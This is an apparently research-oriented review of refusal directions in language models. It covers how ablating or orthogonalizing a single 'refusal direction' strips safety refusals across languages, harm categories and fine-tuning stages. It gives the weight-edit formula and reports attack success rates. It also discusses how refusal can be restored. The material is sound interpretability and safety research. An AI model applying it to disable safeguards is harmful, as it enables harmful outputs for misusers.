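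Refusals in Bashkir probably depend little on the difference-in-means direction computed from Bashkir prompts. Ablating the English direction removed most of these refusals, yet the two directions have a cosine of −0.01 at that layer. Ablating the English one would therefore leave more than 99.9% of the Bashkir one intact there.

### Is the language at fault, or the estimate?

A simple explanation is that the Bashkir and Tajik directions are bad estimates. When a model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, the difference between its average activations on the two sets reflects both refusal and harmful content. When it answers most prompts in both sets, the difference reflects harmful content but little refusal. Ablating that direction could leave refusal mostly intact even if the model has a refusal direction in that language.

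Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova followed, depends on refusals at several points. It first discards harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse, based on the probability that its answer will start with a typical refusal word. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. If the model refuses these as often as it refuses the test prompts, the filter would leave about 31 prompts in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, fewer than the 128 the procedure calls for.

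The procedure also takes the typical refusal words from the model's own answers in each language. It then tests many candidate directions and keeps the one whose removal makes those words least likely. If the answers contain few refusals, there is little basis for choosing either the words or the direction.

A poor choice of direction can ruin the result even in English. On Llama-3.1-8B, the English direction that Wang and colleagues selected reduced the refusal rate from 99% to 2%. Two other difference-in-means candidates, computed from the same prompts, left it at 100% and 55%. If the procedure picked a similarly poor candidate in Bashkir, Bashkir would appear to have no transferable refusal direction.

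Their results for Yoruba also fit this explanation. Directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly on Llama and Qwen but somewhat better on Gemma, which refuses more harmful prompts in Yoruba than the other two. The language and the translations were the same for all three models, so neither can explain the difference between them. But this doesn't prove that poor estimates caused the weak transfer, since Gemma's representations of refusal in Yoruba and English may also be more alike than those of the other two models.

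Estimating an English direction from only 20 or 30 refused prompts could help separate the two explanations. If that direction also failed, small samples would be enough to explain the Tajik and Bashkir results, but if it worked, the languages themselves would be a more likely cause. Ivanova didn't run this test, and her confidence intervals don't settle the question because they account for the choice of test prompts but not the prompts used to compute each direction. She also tested only one model and three added languages, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

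The distinction matters little to someone who wants to remove refusals, because they can compute the direction from English instead. It matters more for the claim that refusal is universal across languages, because a bad estimate isn't evidence for or against that claim.

### Evidence from more languages

The most direct challenge to parallel directions is *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts and also wrote versions that fit local culture, so poor translation is less likely to explain its results than PolyRefuse's.

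At the layer they report in detail, the cosine between the English direction and each African language's direction was between about −0.15 and 0.15 in nearly every case. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 0.46, but even there, by the arithmetic above, ablating the English direction would leave 0.89 of the Swahili one. The culturally adapted prompts gave nearly the same directions as the literal translations, with cosines of at least 0.95, so wording seems to have mattered much less than language.

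Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages. But the estimation problem affects their study at least as much as Ivanova's. They calculated that the models had, on average, only about a 1% chance of giving a standard refusal to the harmful prompts. Their measure misses refusals in unexpected wording or another language, but if the true rate is anywhere near 1%, a difference-in-means vector will contain almost no refusal signal. They also didn't ablate any direction, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their cosine similarities therefore don't show that an English direction would fail to remove refusals in Hausa or Twi.

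In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts in each language, then measured the angle between the directions that the English and non-English classifiers relied on. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees (a cosine of 0.77 to 0.42) even for well-resourced languages, and close to 90 degrees for those in the lowest tier. These angles don't contradict the high cosines that Wang and colleagues found with difference-in-means, because two classifiers can separate the same prompts equally well while relying on different features.

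Ifebi and colleagues also looked for several English refusal directions at once and measured how well each one separated harmful from harmless prompts in other languages. Only the main direction separated them consistently. On Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The gaps were 6.1 and 3.8 on Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 on Llama. Along the additional directions, the gaps in other languages were near zero or negative. This supports the idea of a single shared direction, although even the main one showed almost no gap in the lowest tier.

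Ifebi and colleagues argue that the refusal mechanism remains intact in low-resource languages but receives too little input to trigger it. This explanation fits Ivanova's finding that the English direction controls most of the few refusals in Tajik and Bashkir. It fits less well with Aziz and colleagues' finding that Qwen often answered harmful prompts even after they added the direction. Ifebi and colleagues also measured activations without testing the effect of removing the direction.

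Results for individual languages are less consistent than the general trend. Ifebi and colleagues found almost no gap along the main direction for Swahili on any of their models, including Llama, but Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili on Llama was the one case with substantial similarity to English. The two teams used different prompts and computed directions differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

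## Does one direction cover every kind of harmful request?

Removing a single refusal direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, whether they involve hate speech, crime or unqualified professional advice. It works less well when the model refuses for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as an unclear request or a task it can't do. When researchers compute a direction for each kind of refusal separately, the directions differ somewhat, but that doesn't mean they have to remove every one.

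### Different directions can share a trigger

Prompts about hate speech and prompts about crime could yield different refusal directions even if removing one direction stops the model from refusing either kind of prompt. The two directions only need to share the part that triggers refusal, as with directions from different languages.

Suppose the difference-in-means vector for each category is the sum of a shared part s, which triggers refusal, and a part t, which reflects the category's topic and wording. If the t parts of two categories have the same length and are perpendicular to each other and to s, the cosine between the two vectors is

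cos = |s|² / (|s|² + |t|²)

where |s| and |t| are lengths. If s and t are equally long, the cosine is only 0.5, yet removing s would stop refusals in both categories. We therefore can't tell from the cosines alone how many directions an edit has to remove.

### How similar the directions are

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six kinds concern safety or content policy: two general sets of harmful prompts, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Four have little to do with harm: requests that treat the model as a person, ask for something it can't do, leave out necessary information, or have no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with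 harmless ones that resemble them.

On Gemma, the cosine similarities between the six safety directions average 0.77 and range from 0.51 to 0.92. The average between those six and the four directions unrelated to harm is 0.47. Directions computed from different samples of the same category nearly always have a cosine similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain these gaps.

Some of the differences between these directions might come from the datasets. For ten of the 11 categories, the harmless prompts came from one dataset, WildGuardMix, but most of the prompts the model should refuse came from other datasets. Four of the safety sets came from SorryBench, so their directions may all include the difference in style between SorryBench and WildGuardMix, which would make them look more alike. Those four directions have an average cosine of 0.81 with one another but only 0.65 with the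 direction whose harmful prompts also came from WildGuardMix.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that refusal directions were even more similar when all the harm categories came from one dataset. On Qwen2-7B, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the directions for the other categories.

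### What remains after removing one direction

Joad and colleagues also removed one direction, computed from safety prompts, and counted the remaining refusals on 47 prompts per category. The table shows the results.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (WildGuardMix) | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Harmful prompts (CoCoNot) | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
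| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unqualified advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful prompts (XSTest) | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Asks for something it can't do | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Leaves out information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |

Gemma had refused all of these prompts before the ablation. Afterwards it refused an average of 5% in the first seven categories and 42% in the last four. With 47 prompts per category, a category with no refusals could still have a true refusal rate of about 6%, but the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

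The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the prompts were chosen from those Gemma had refused. These two models may have answered some of them even without the ablation, so a low refusal figure may overstate its effect. Llama's high figures on CoCoNot and XSTest are more informative, since they show that it still refused some harmful prompts after the ablation.

Some of the remaining refusals in the last four categories may not be refusals in the usual sense. If someone asks a text-only model to draw a portrait, "I can't draw" is true, and removing a direction won't give the model the ability. The judge model, WildGuard, is less reliable on such answers. Its labels matched people's on 96% of the XSTest responses they all labelled the same way, but on the disputed responses it sometimes counted a request for clarification, or partial help after a disclaimer, as a refusal.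 The 42% average on Gemma may therefore include honest or partly helpful answers.

### When a category's own direction doesn't work

In another test, Joad and colleagues removed each category's direction separately and measured refusals on prompts pooled from all 11 categories. On Gemma, the results look like strong evidence against a single direction. Removing any one of 10 directions stopped fewer than 5% of refusals, and removing the most effective one, for help with crimes, stopped only 14%.

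But removing these directions also failed to stop refusals in their own categories. Removing the hate-speech direction changed the outcome for just one of the 227 pooled prompts, so Gemma must still have refused nearly all the hate-speech prompts among them. If a separate direction controlled each kind of refusal, and this one controlled refusals of hate speech, removing it should at least have stopped those refusals.

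Prompt selection is a more likely explanation. A direction computed from a different but equally large selection of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 76% of Gemma's refusals, while the original WildGuardMix direction stopped 2%. The new direction stopped 96% of refusals in the safety categories, including XSTest, but only 25% in the other four. Two estimates of what should be the same direction can have very different effects, as also happened with the English directions on Llama.

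Joad and colleagues argue that a direction computed from all 11 categories generalizes much better, and they report in their summary table that it stopped 81% of refusals on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. Their detailed results don't support those figures, because directions computed from prompts sampled evenly across the categories stopped an average of 46%, 38% and 35%. The higher figures match the best result for each model among several ways of choosing prompts, and Qwen's best result came from WildGuardMix alone.

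On Qwen, the direction computed only from WildGuardMix also stopped 76% of refusals in the four categories unrelated to harm. This weakens the argument that a direction needs to draw on many categories, but it supports the idea that different refusals have something in common.

### A shared core with specific parts

Adding the directions gave more uniform results than removing them. At the highest strength Joad and colleagues used, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They describe the directions as acting like a single control knob.

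The directions have similar effects partly because they were added so strongly. Once a model refuses almost everything, their effects can't differ much. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 38% of harmless prompts with the directions for three of the categories unrelated to harm, but 82% with the direction for unqualified advice. The effect also varied by model. On Qwen, adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at about 50%, where it had started.

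The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. Adding the direction for unsupported requests to Gemma made it cite its own limitations in every refusal, even though the prompts were harmful. With the direction for help with crimes, 88% of refusals cited safety or ethics. On Llama, the stated reasons matched the directions less closely.

The researchers looked for a common mechanism using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and people can often work out what it responds to. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered.

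Gemma's dictionary has 16,384 features at each layer Joad and colleagues examined. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features for each category were the same in all 11 categories. They conclude that refusal has a shared core, with additional features for particular subjects or styles of refusal. On this account, the core makes the model refuse and the additional features affect the content of the refusal.

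The overlap probably overstates the size of the core. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that are almost never active on either set of prompts. Such features could rank similarly in every category even if they are unrelated to refusal.

The steering results are better evidence because the experiments used only the top ten features for each category. Adding the average of those features' directions also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. But even some of the top features are hard to interpret. A language model labelled one of them as commissioned harmful communications when given prompts from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when given only CoCoNot prompts.

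### A cone of effective directions

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction could suppress refusal, but they left open whether removing other directions would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for more directions by training a random vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalized any vector whose removal changed the answers to harmless prompts.

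They then searched for whole regions of effective directions. Starting from N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, they considered every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

These combinations form a cone. One vector gives a single direction, and two give a flat 90-degree wedge. They trained the vectors so that directions throughout the cone would control refusal, then sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time.

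They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, though this effect was weaker in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so the refusal direction is not unique.

However, a model with many effective directions isn't necessarily harder to edit, because removing any one of them may be enough. If a lamp is wired through five switches in a row, opening any one turns it off. Opening more would be necessary only if the switches were on parallel wires, each able to keep the lamp lit.

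In the cone results, removing just one direction was often enough to make the model answer a harmful request. This can happen even when the directions are perpendicular, because each layer uses what earlier layers produced. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers.

### Evidence for parallel routes to refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They called two directions representationally independent if removing either one didn't change the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations at any layer. They trained several directions to meet this condition as closely as possible. Removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random direction, but each new direction tended to be less effective than the last.

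On Gemma-2-2B, attack success rose with each additional independent direction removed. Removing up to three together worked no better than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction, but removing four worked better. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. These results suggest that the model has more than one route to refusal.

These results come from a single small model. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct directions. They report only overall attack success, so we can't tell whether, for example, one direction works for requests about weapons and another for requests about fraud.

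There is weak evidence that different directions work on different prompts. Choosing the best of a few directions from a cone for each prompt produced more harmful answers than choosing the best of the same number of randomly sampled answers with one direction removed. The advantage shrank with more attempts, which suggests that random sampling could eventually produce most of the same answers.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

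A model could also recognize a harmful request without refusing it, as may happen in languages with little training data. Zhao and colleagues looked for separate signals of recognition and refusal by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last of the markers that follow it and prompt a chat model to answer.

At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model answered had activations similar to those of harmful prompts it refused. At the final marker, their activations were closer to those of harmless prompts it answered. Harmless prompts that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that a judgement about harm is more prominent at the end of the request, and the decision to refuse is more prominent at the final marker. Removing the markers reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 96% to 59% on Llama-3-8B, and by smaller amounts on Llama-2-7B and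 Qwen2-7B.

They computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine between them averaged about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless prompts, so they needed another test to distinguish the two effects. They asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. If adding a direction made the model see a harmless prompt as harmful, its answer would change from "No" to "Certainly", even though "No" sounds more like a refusal.

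Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts often changed the model's answer from "No", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model call harmful prompts harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing because it pushed the model towards the answer that sounds less like a refusal. The results for the refusal direction are more ambiguous, because that direction may simply favour words such as "No". Adding it would then produce "No" and subtracting it would produce "Certainly", however the model had classified the prompt. The test therefore doesn't establish that the refusal direction leaves this classification unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also applied the refusal direction to more tokens than the harmfulness direction, because it had little effect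 otherwise.

The harmfulness directions varied more between categories than the refusal directions did. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for the category of hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" for all of the category's test prompts. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect, but the direction for political campaigning produced "No" for only 32% of the prompts, and the average direction over all categories did so for 52%.

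Models may therefore detect different kinds of harm in different ways and then pass the result to a more general refusal mechanism. This would explain how one edit can affect refusals for both hate speech and crime. It would also mean that an abliterated model could still detect harm in a request it answers. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in models fine-tuned on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, but they didn't repeat the test on permanently abliterated models.

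### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions they can't answer reliably, such as questions about a person who doesn't exist. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contains a question about something fictional or unknowable, a request for something real but sensitive, and a slightly altered version of each that the model should answer. Because the prompts are closely matched, topic and wording are less likely to explain the results than in comparisons between separate datasets.

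They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 on all six models. Joad and colleagues' results give a much lower average, 0.47, between safety directions and directions unrelated to harm. Better matching may explain part of the difference, though choosing the most similar layer also raises the cosine similarity.

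Son and colleagues then measured how much of each direction lies along the line midway between the two. They got 0.92 to 0.95, which they take to mean that the shared part dominates. But for two directions of length 1, this number is always √((1 + c) / 2), where c is the cosine between them, so it adds no evidence beyond the cosine. Even perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

A classifier trained to separate sensitive prompts from their harmless versions also separated unknowable prompts from their answerable versions with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unknowable prompts and tested on the sensitive ones was only 58% to 63% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The signal for safety refusals thus seems to carry over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. The two types of refusal differed markedly only in the final layers, where the safety signal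 was associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. If so, removing the shared commitment to refuse could also make a model answer questions it would have declined for lack of knowledge. Their behavioural tests added directions instead of removing them, and refusals rose sharply on one model but only slightly on another. In the closest test of removal, Joad and colleagues found that removing their safety direction stopped 55% to 66% of Gemma's refusals in the four categories unrelated to harm. Those categories cover more than missing knowledge, so the result supports the prediction only indirectly.

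### Political censorship and finer categories

Political censorship may also work differently, because a model trained to avoid certain political subjects may decline them for reasons that have little to do with harm. Instead of declining, it may change the subject or repeat an official position, which a judge model could count as compliance. Joad and colleagues included a Chinese model, Qwen-7B, but none of their 11 categories isolates censored subjects, so their results don't show whether removing a safety direction would also remove censorship.

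Their harm categories are also too broad to show how ablation affects cybersecurity requests. The category for help with crimes includes malware requests along with many other offences. Gemma refused none of the 47 prompts in that category after ablation, so no type of crime among them was resistant. Llama still refused 11%, or about five prompts, and the category average doesn't show whether those were spread across offences or concentrated in one, such as malware.

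## Do later fine-tunes restore refusal or inherit its removal?

A model fine-tuned from an abliterated one will probably inherit the loss of refusals, unless the new training data contain refusals. Training on ordinary tasks such as coding tends to weaken refusal even in unedited models, so it is unlikely to restore refusal in abliterated ones. But abliteration doesn't stop a model from learning to refuse again, and a few hundred refusals in the data could be enough to teach it. These conclusions rest mainly on experiments with unedited models and on the mathematics of the edit.

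### Refusal in base models

Whether a refusal direction works in later versions of a model depends partly on when the direction forms. A base model, which has had only pretraining, already refuses some harmful requests, and post-training teaches it to refuse reliably. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained versions, Meta's Instruct model and Tulu 3 SFT. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu 3 SFT from the same base by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

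The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model and removed it while the models ran. The table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I can't".

| Direction removed | Base | Tulu 3 SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| From the base model | 17% | 99% | 95% |
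| From Tulu 3 SFT | not tested | 79% | 36% |
| From Instruct | not tested | not tested | 1% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on refusals in the two post-trained models, and its cosine similarity with their directions was very low. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of limited use afterwards.

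The results from adding the direction are less clear-cut. Adding the base direction while the models read harmless prompts raised refusals from 0% to only 8% in Instruct, but from 1% to 85% in Tulu 3 SFT. The base direction can therefore trigger refusal in at least one post-trained model, even though removing it doesn't prevent refusal in that model.

The base model's refusal direction may also be a poor estimate, for the same reason as the Bashkir and Tajik directions. Du and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful prompts. If the base model refused these as often as it refused the test prompts, it refused only about 27 of them.

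Du and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that a refusal direction taken from an instruct model worked in the base model. If so, the base model can already respond to the direction, even if its own activations don't yield a good estimate of it.

Some directions change less in post-training. Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction for whether a statement is true altered the post-trained models' true-or-false answers about as well as those models' own directions did. So comparing activations across different models doesn't fully explain why the refusal direction transfers poorly.

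Base models can also distinguish many harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), classifiers trained on the activations of three base models reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their post-trained versions. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.83 to 0.85, so vocabulary could account for much of this performance. Still, the small gap between base and post-trained models suggests that post-training does less to help models recognize harmful requests than to make them refuse.

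### From one post-trained model to another

Refusal directions carry over better between post-trained models. Removing the Tulu direction from Instruct cut refusals from 98% to 36%, although neither model descends from the other. Different developers trained the two models from the same base on different data, but still produced overlapping refusal directions.

Oddly, the Tulu direction worked better on Instruct than on Tulu 3 SFT itself, which still refused 79% of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning may leave a model with several mechanisms that produce refusal, or the procedure may have selected a poor direction for that model.

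Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a similar weakness in OLMo-2-1B after supervised fine-tuning. The model's developer, also the Allen Institute for AI, has released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each stage of training. The checkpoints run from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers to the final Instruct model. Because each checkpoint builds on the one before it, the series shows more directly than the Llama comparison when the direction appears.

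Using 60 harmful prompts, Labunets computed a direction from each checkpoint and removed it from the same checkpoint. The base model rarely refused, and removing its direction made almost no difference. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Removing the direction reduced refusals in all four, but much less in the SFT checkpoint than in the three after it.

From the SFT checkpoint onwards, the directions were closely aligned with the final model's and had similar lengths, so a large change in direction doesn't explain the weaker effect. Labunets notes that the stages differ in data and objectives, so the comparison can't show which part of training caused the later increase. Labunets also didn't remove one checkpoint's direction from another checkpoint, although the close alignment suggests that this would work.

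In both model families, a usable refusal direction is present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and later or parallel post-training keeps much of it. It isn't clear how general this is, because there are only two families and both used SFT data from the same institute.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal

Most people who fine-tune a released model want it to do a particular job. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, examined how such fine-tuning affects refusal in the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model to write code, summarize German text and answer science questions, one task after another, with 5,000 examples per task. They tried all six orders.

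Attack success rose in every training order. Mistral's average rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Gemma-2-9B was more resistant, and its attack success rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Training on code alone, with a third as many examples, still raised attack success by 17.5 percentage points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

The models also refused fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On one difficult set of these prompts, refusals fell from 13.0% to 4.0% for Mistral and from 72.4% to 12.3% for Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to make a model more willing to answer in general.

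Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also recomputed the refusal direction after each task. The table shows averages over three of the six orders, with refusal rates from a separate set of 60 harmful prompts. The last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when they removed the model's current refusal direction. A negative number means refusals increased.

| Model | Refusal rate | Length of direction | Cosine with original | Refusals removed by ablation |
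|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 72% | 2.89 | 1.00 | 42% |
| Mistral, after three tasks | 15% | 2.08 | 0.74 | −29% |
| Llama, original | 97% | 2.77 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Llama, after three tasks | 64% | 2.43 | 0.89 | 65% |

In both models, the direction became shorter and rotated away from the original. A shorter direction means the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together. The changes were larger in Mistral, which also lost more of its refusals.

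On Llama, ablation removed 69% of refusals after the first task and 65% after the second and third. The model refused less often after fine-tuning, but its remaining refusals depended on its current refusal direction about as much as before.

The negative figure for Mistral reflects a difference of only about three prompts. A 15% refusal rate is about nine of the 60 prompts, and a 29% increase would bring that to about twelve. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds, the average change was −26% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so ablation may have had no real effect.

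They always recomputed the direction, so they didn't test whether the original one still works after fine-tuning. By the arithmetic used earlier for English and German, removing the original direction would leave 0.45 of the length of Llama's new direction and 0.68 of Mistral's. Removing the original direction might therefore still prevent many refusals in the fine-tuned Llama, but this is less likely for Mistral.

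Ablation was also weaker here than in most of the experiments described earlier, even before any fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used one fixed layer per model instead of searching for the best direction, and their harmless prompts resembled harmful requests. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing stages of training than for judging how much of a model's refusal any single direction could remove.

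The order of the tasks also mattered. Attack success on Llama rose to only 10.4% after fine-tuning on science questions when that task came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. The effect of a fine-tune thus depends on the model's earlier training, so these results may not apply to abliterated models.

### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers removes refusal much faster. Lee and colleagues trained six post-trained models on 100 such examples each, and refusal rates fell from 91–100% to 0–6%.

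Although the models no longer acted on the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, their activations still preserved much of it. A classifier that Lee and colleagues had trained on the original activations reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995 after the harmful fine-tuning, without retraining. But its original cut-off often classified prompts little better than chance, because the scores had shifted.

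In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, copying the original model's complete activation into the damaged model at one layer, about halfway through the network, restored refusals on 77% to 91% of prompts. The later layers could still produce a refusal if they received the right input, even though the harmful training had changed them too.

Restoring the refusal direction alone recovered little on the same model, so harmful fine-tuning had changed more than the component that abliteration removes. An abliterated model may be easier to repair in this respect, because abliteration removes only the chosen direction from what each matrix adds to the residual stream.

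### Why the edit doesn't block later training

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the weight edit behind abliteration, known as weight orthogonalization. It applies to every matrix of weights that adds to the residual stream. If W is one of these matrices and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

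W′ = W − r (rᵀW)

Here rᵀW measures how strongly each column of W points along r, and the formula subtracts that part. For any input z, the component of the output along r is then

r · (W′z) = r · (Wz) − (r · r)(r · Wz) = 0

because r · r is 1. The edited matrix can't write along r for any prompt. If every such matrix gets the same edit, the result is the same as removing r from the activations at run time, as Arditi and colleagues show.

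Further training affects the two methods differently. Run-time ablation repeats the subtraction on every activation, so it would also remove anything that later training adds along r. The weight edit happens only once. If training then changes the edited matrix by ΔW, the output for an input z has a component r · (ΔWz) along r, which can be nonzero.

We can see when it would stop being zero by looking at a single step of training. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, which shows how a small change in that output would raise the loss. For one input z, gradient descent with step size η makes the change

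ΔW = −η g zᵀ

On a later input z₂, the updated matrix then writes along r by the amount

r · (ΔWz₂) = −η (r · g)(z · z₂)

If moving the output along r makes the training answer more likely, r · g is negative and the training step restores some of the output along r. The effect is largest when z₂ resembles z, so training on refusals of harmful prompts should mostly affect similar prompts.

The gradient on refusal examples probably has a component along the refusal direction r, because the edit changes only the matrices that write to the residual stream, not the weights that later layers use to read from it. If those layers still respond to r with a refusal, training can easily make refusals more likely by getting the model to write along r again.

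Labunets's measurements on the unedited OLMo-2-1B support this. Labunets paired harmful prompts with different kinds of answer and calculated how a small training step on the first word of each answer would change the model's activations. The average change in a middle layer pointed towards refusal when the answers were refusals, and roughly the opposite way when they were compliant answers or random English words.

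The main axis of the changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. A random direction in this model's 2,048-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training on refusals tends to use the existing direction, though not exclusively.

Part of the reason may be that refusals often begin with the same word. The model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for that token. Let w_t be the vector for the first token of the training answer, and let p_k be the probability the model gives to token k. A training step then pulls the final activation in the direction

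w_t − Σ p_k w_k

If every refusal begins with "I", the term w_t is the same in every example, so the examples pull in similar directions. Labunets also found that refusals with more varied openings were harder to remove by ablating one direction.

Retrained refusals don't have to use the old direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can control refusal in the same model, so further training could strengthen one that the edit left in place. Checking whether a fine-tuned model writes along r again therefore can't replace measuring how often it refuses.

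### Could refusal return by accident?

A fine-tune on code or summaries gives the model no examples of refusing. Almost any weight change will have a small component along r, but to refuse again, the model would have to write along r specifically on harmful prompts, and strongly enough to change its response. Random changes are unlikely to do this.

Task training lowers an unedited Llama model's refusal rate from 97% to 64%, so we shouldn't expect similar training to restore refusal after abliteration. It may even remove some of the refusals that published abliterated models still show.

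General-purpose instruction data often contain refusals. The Tulu 3 training data, for example, cover many tasks and include refusals of harmful requests. Du and colleagues found that the Llama base model refused 21% of harmful prompts, while the model trained on these data refused 99%. Someone who trained an abliterated model on a similar mixture to improve its general ability could therefore restore refusal without meaning to. Data written by another chat model could have the same effect if they include that model's refusals.

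This comparison is only suggestive, since an abliterated model isn't a base model. It already follows instructions and has been through refusal training, which might make refusal easier to relearn. But fine-tuning usually uses much less data than post-training, and that data may contain few refusals, or refusals concentrated on certain subjects.

A direct test would fine-tune the original model and its abliterated version on two versions of the same dataset, one with no refusals and one with a known number. Measuring refusal in all four models would separate the effect of the edit from that of the training. Measuring how strongly each model writes along the original refusal direction would show whether any returning refusals depend on it.

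### Restoring refusal on purpose

Some researchers, including Krasnodębska and colleagues, start from abliterated models and try to make them refuse again. Experiments on unedited models suggest that this needn't take much data. In another version of their experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 training examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts paired with helpful answers. Attack success on Mistral was 1.0%, compared with 69.6% after training on the same tasks without the safety examples.

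Mistral is the more relevant of the two models here because it gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the test prompts before any fine-tuning. A model that starts with weak refusal can therefore learn to refuse almost everything harmful while it learns other tasks. But Mistral still had a working refusal mechanism to build on, so an abliterated model might need more examples.

The training also raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 13.0% to 66.4%, although nearly a third of the safety examples showed the model how to answer such prompts. A developer who restored refusal in this way would need to test the model on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

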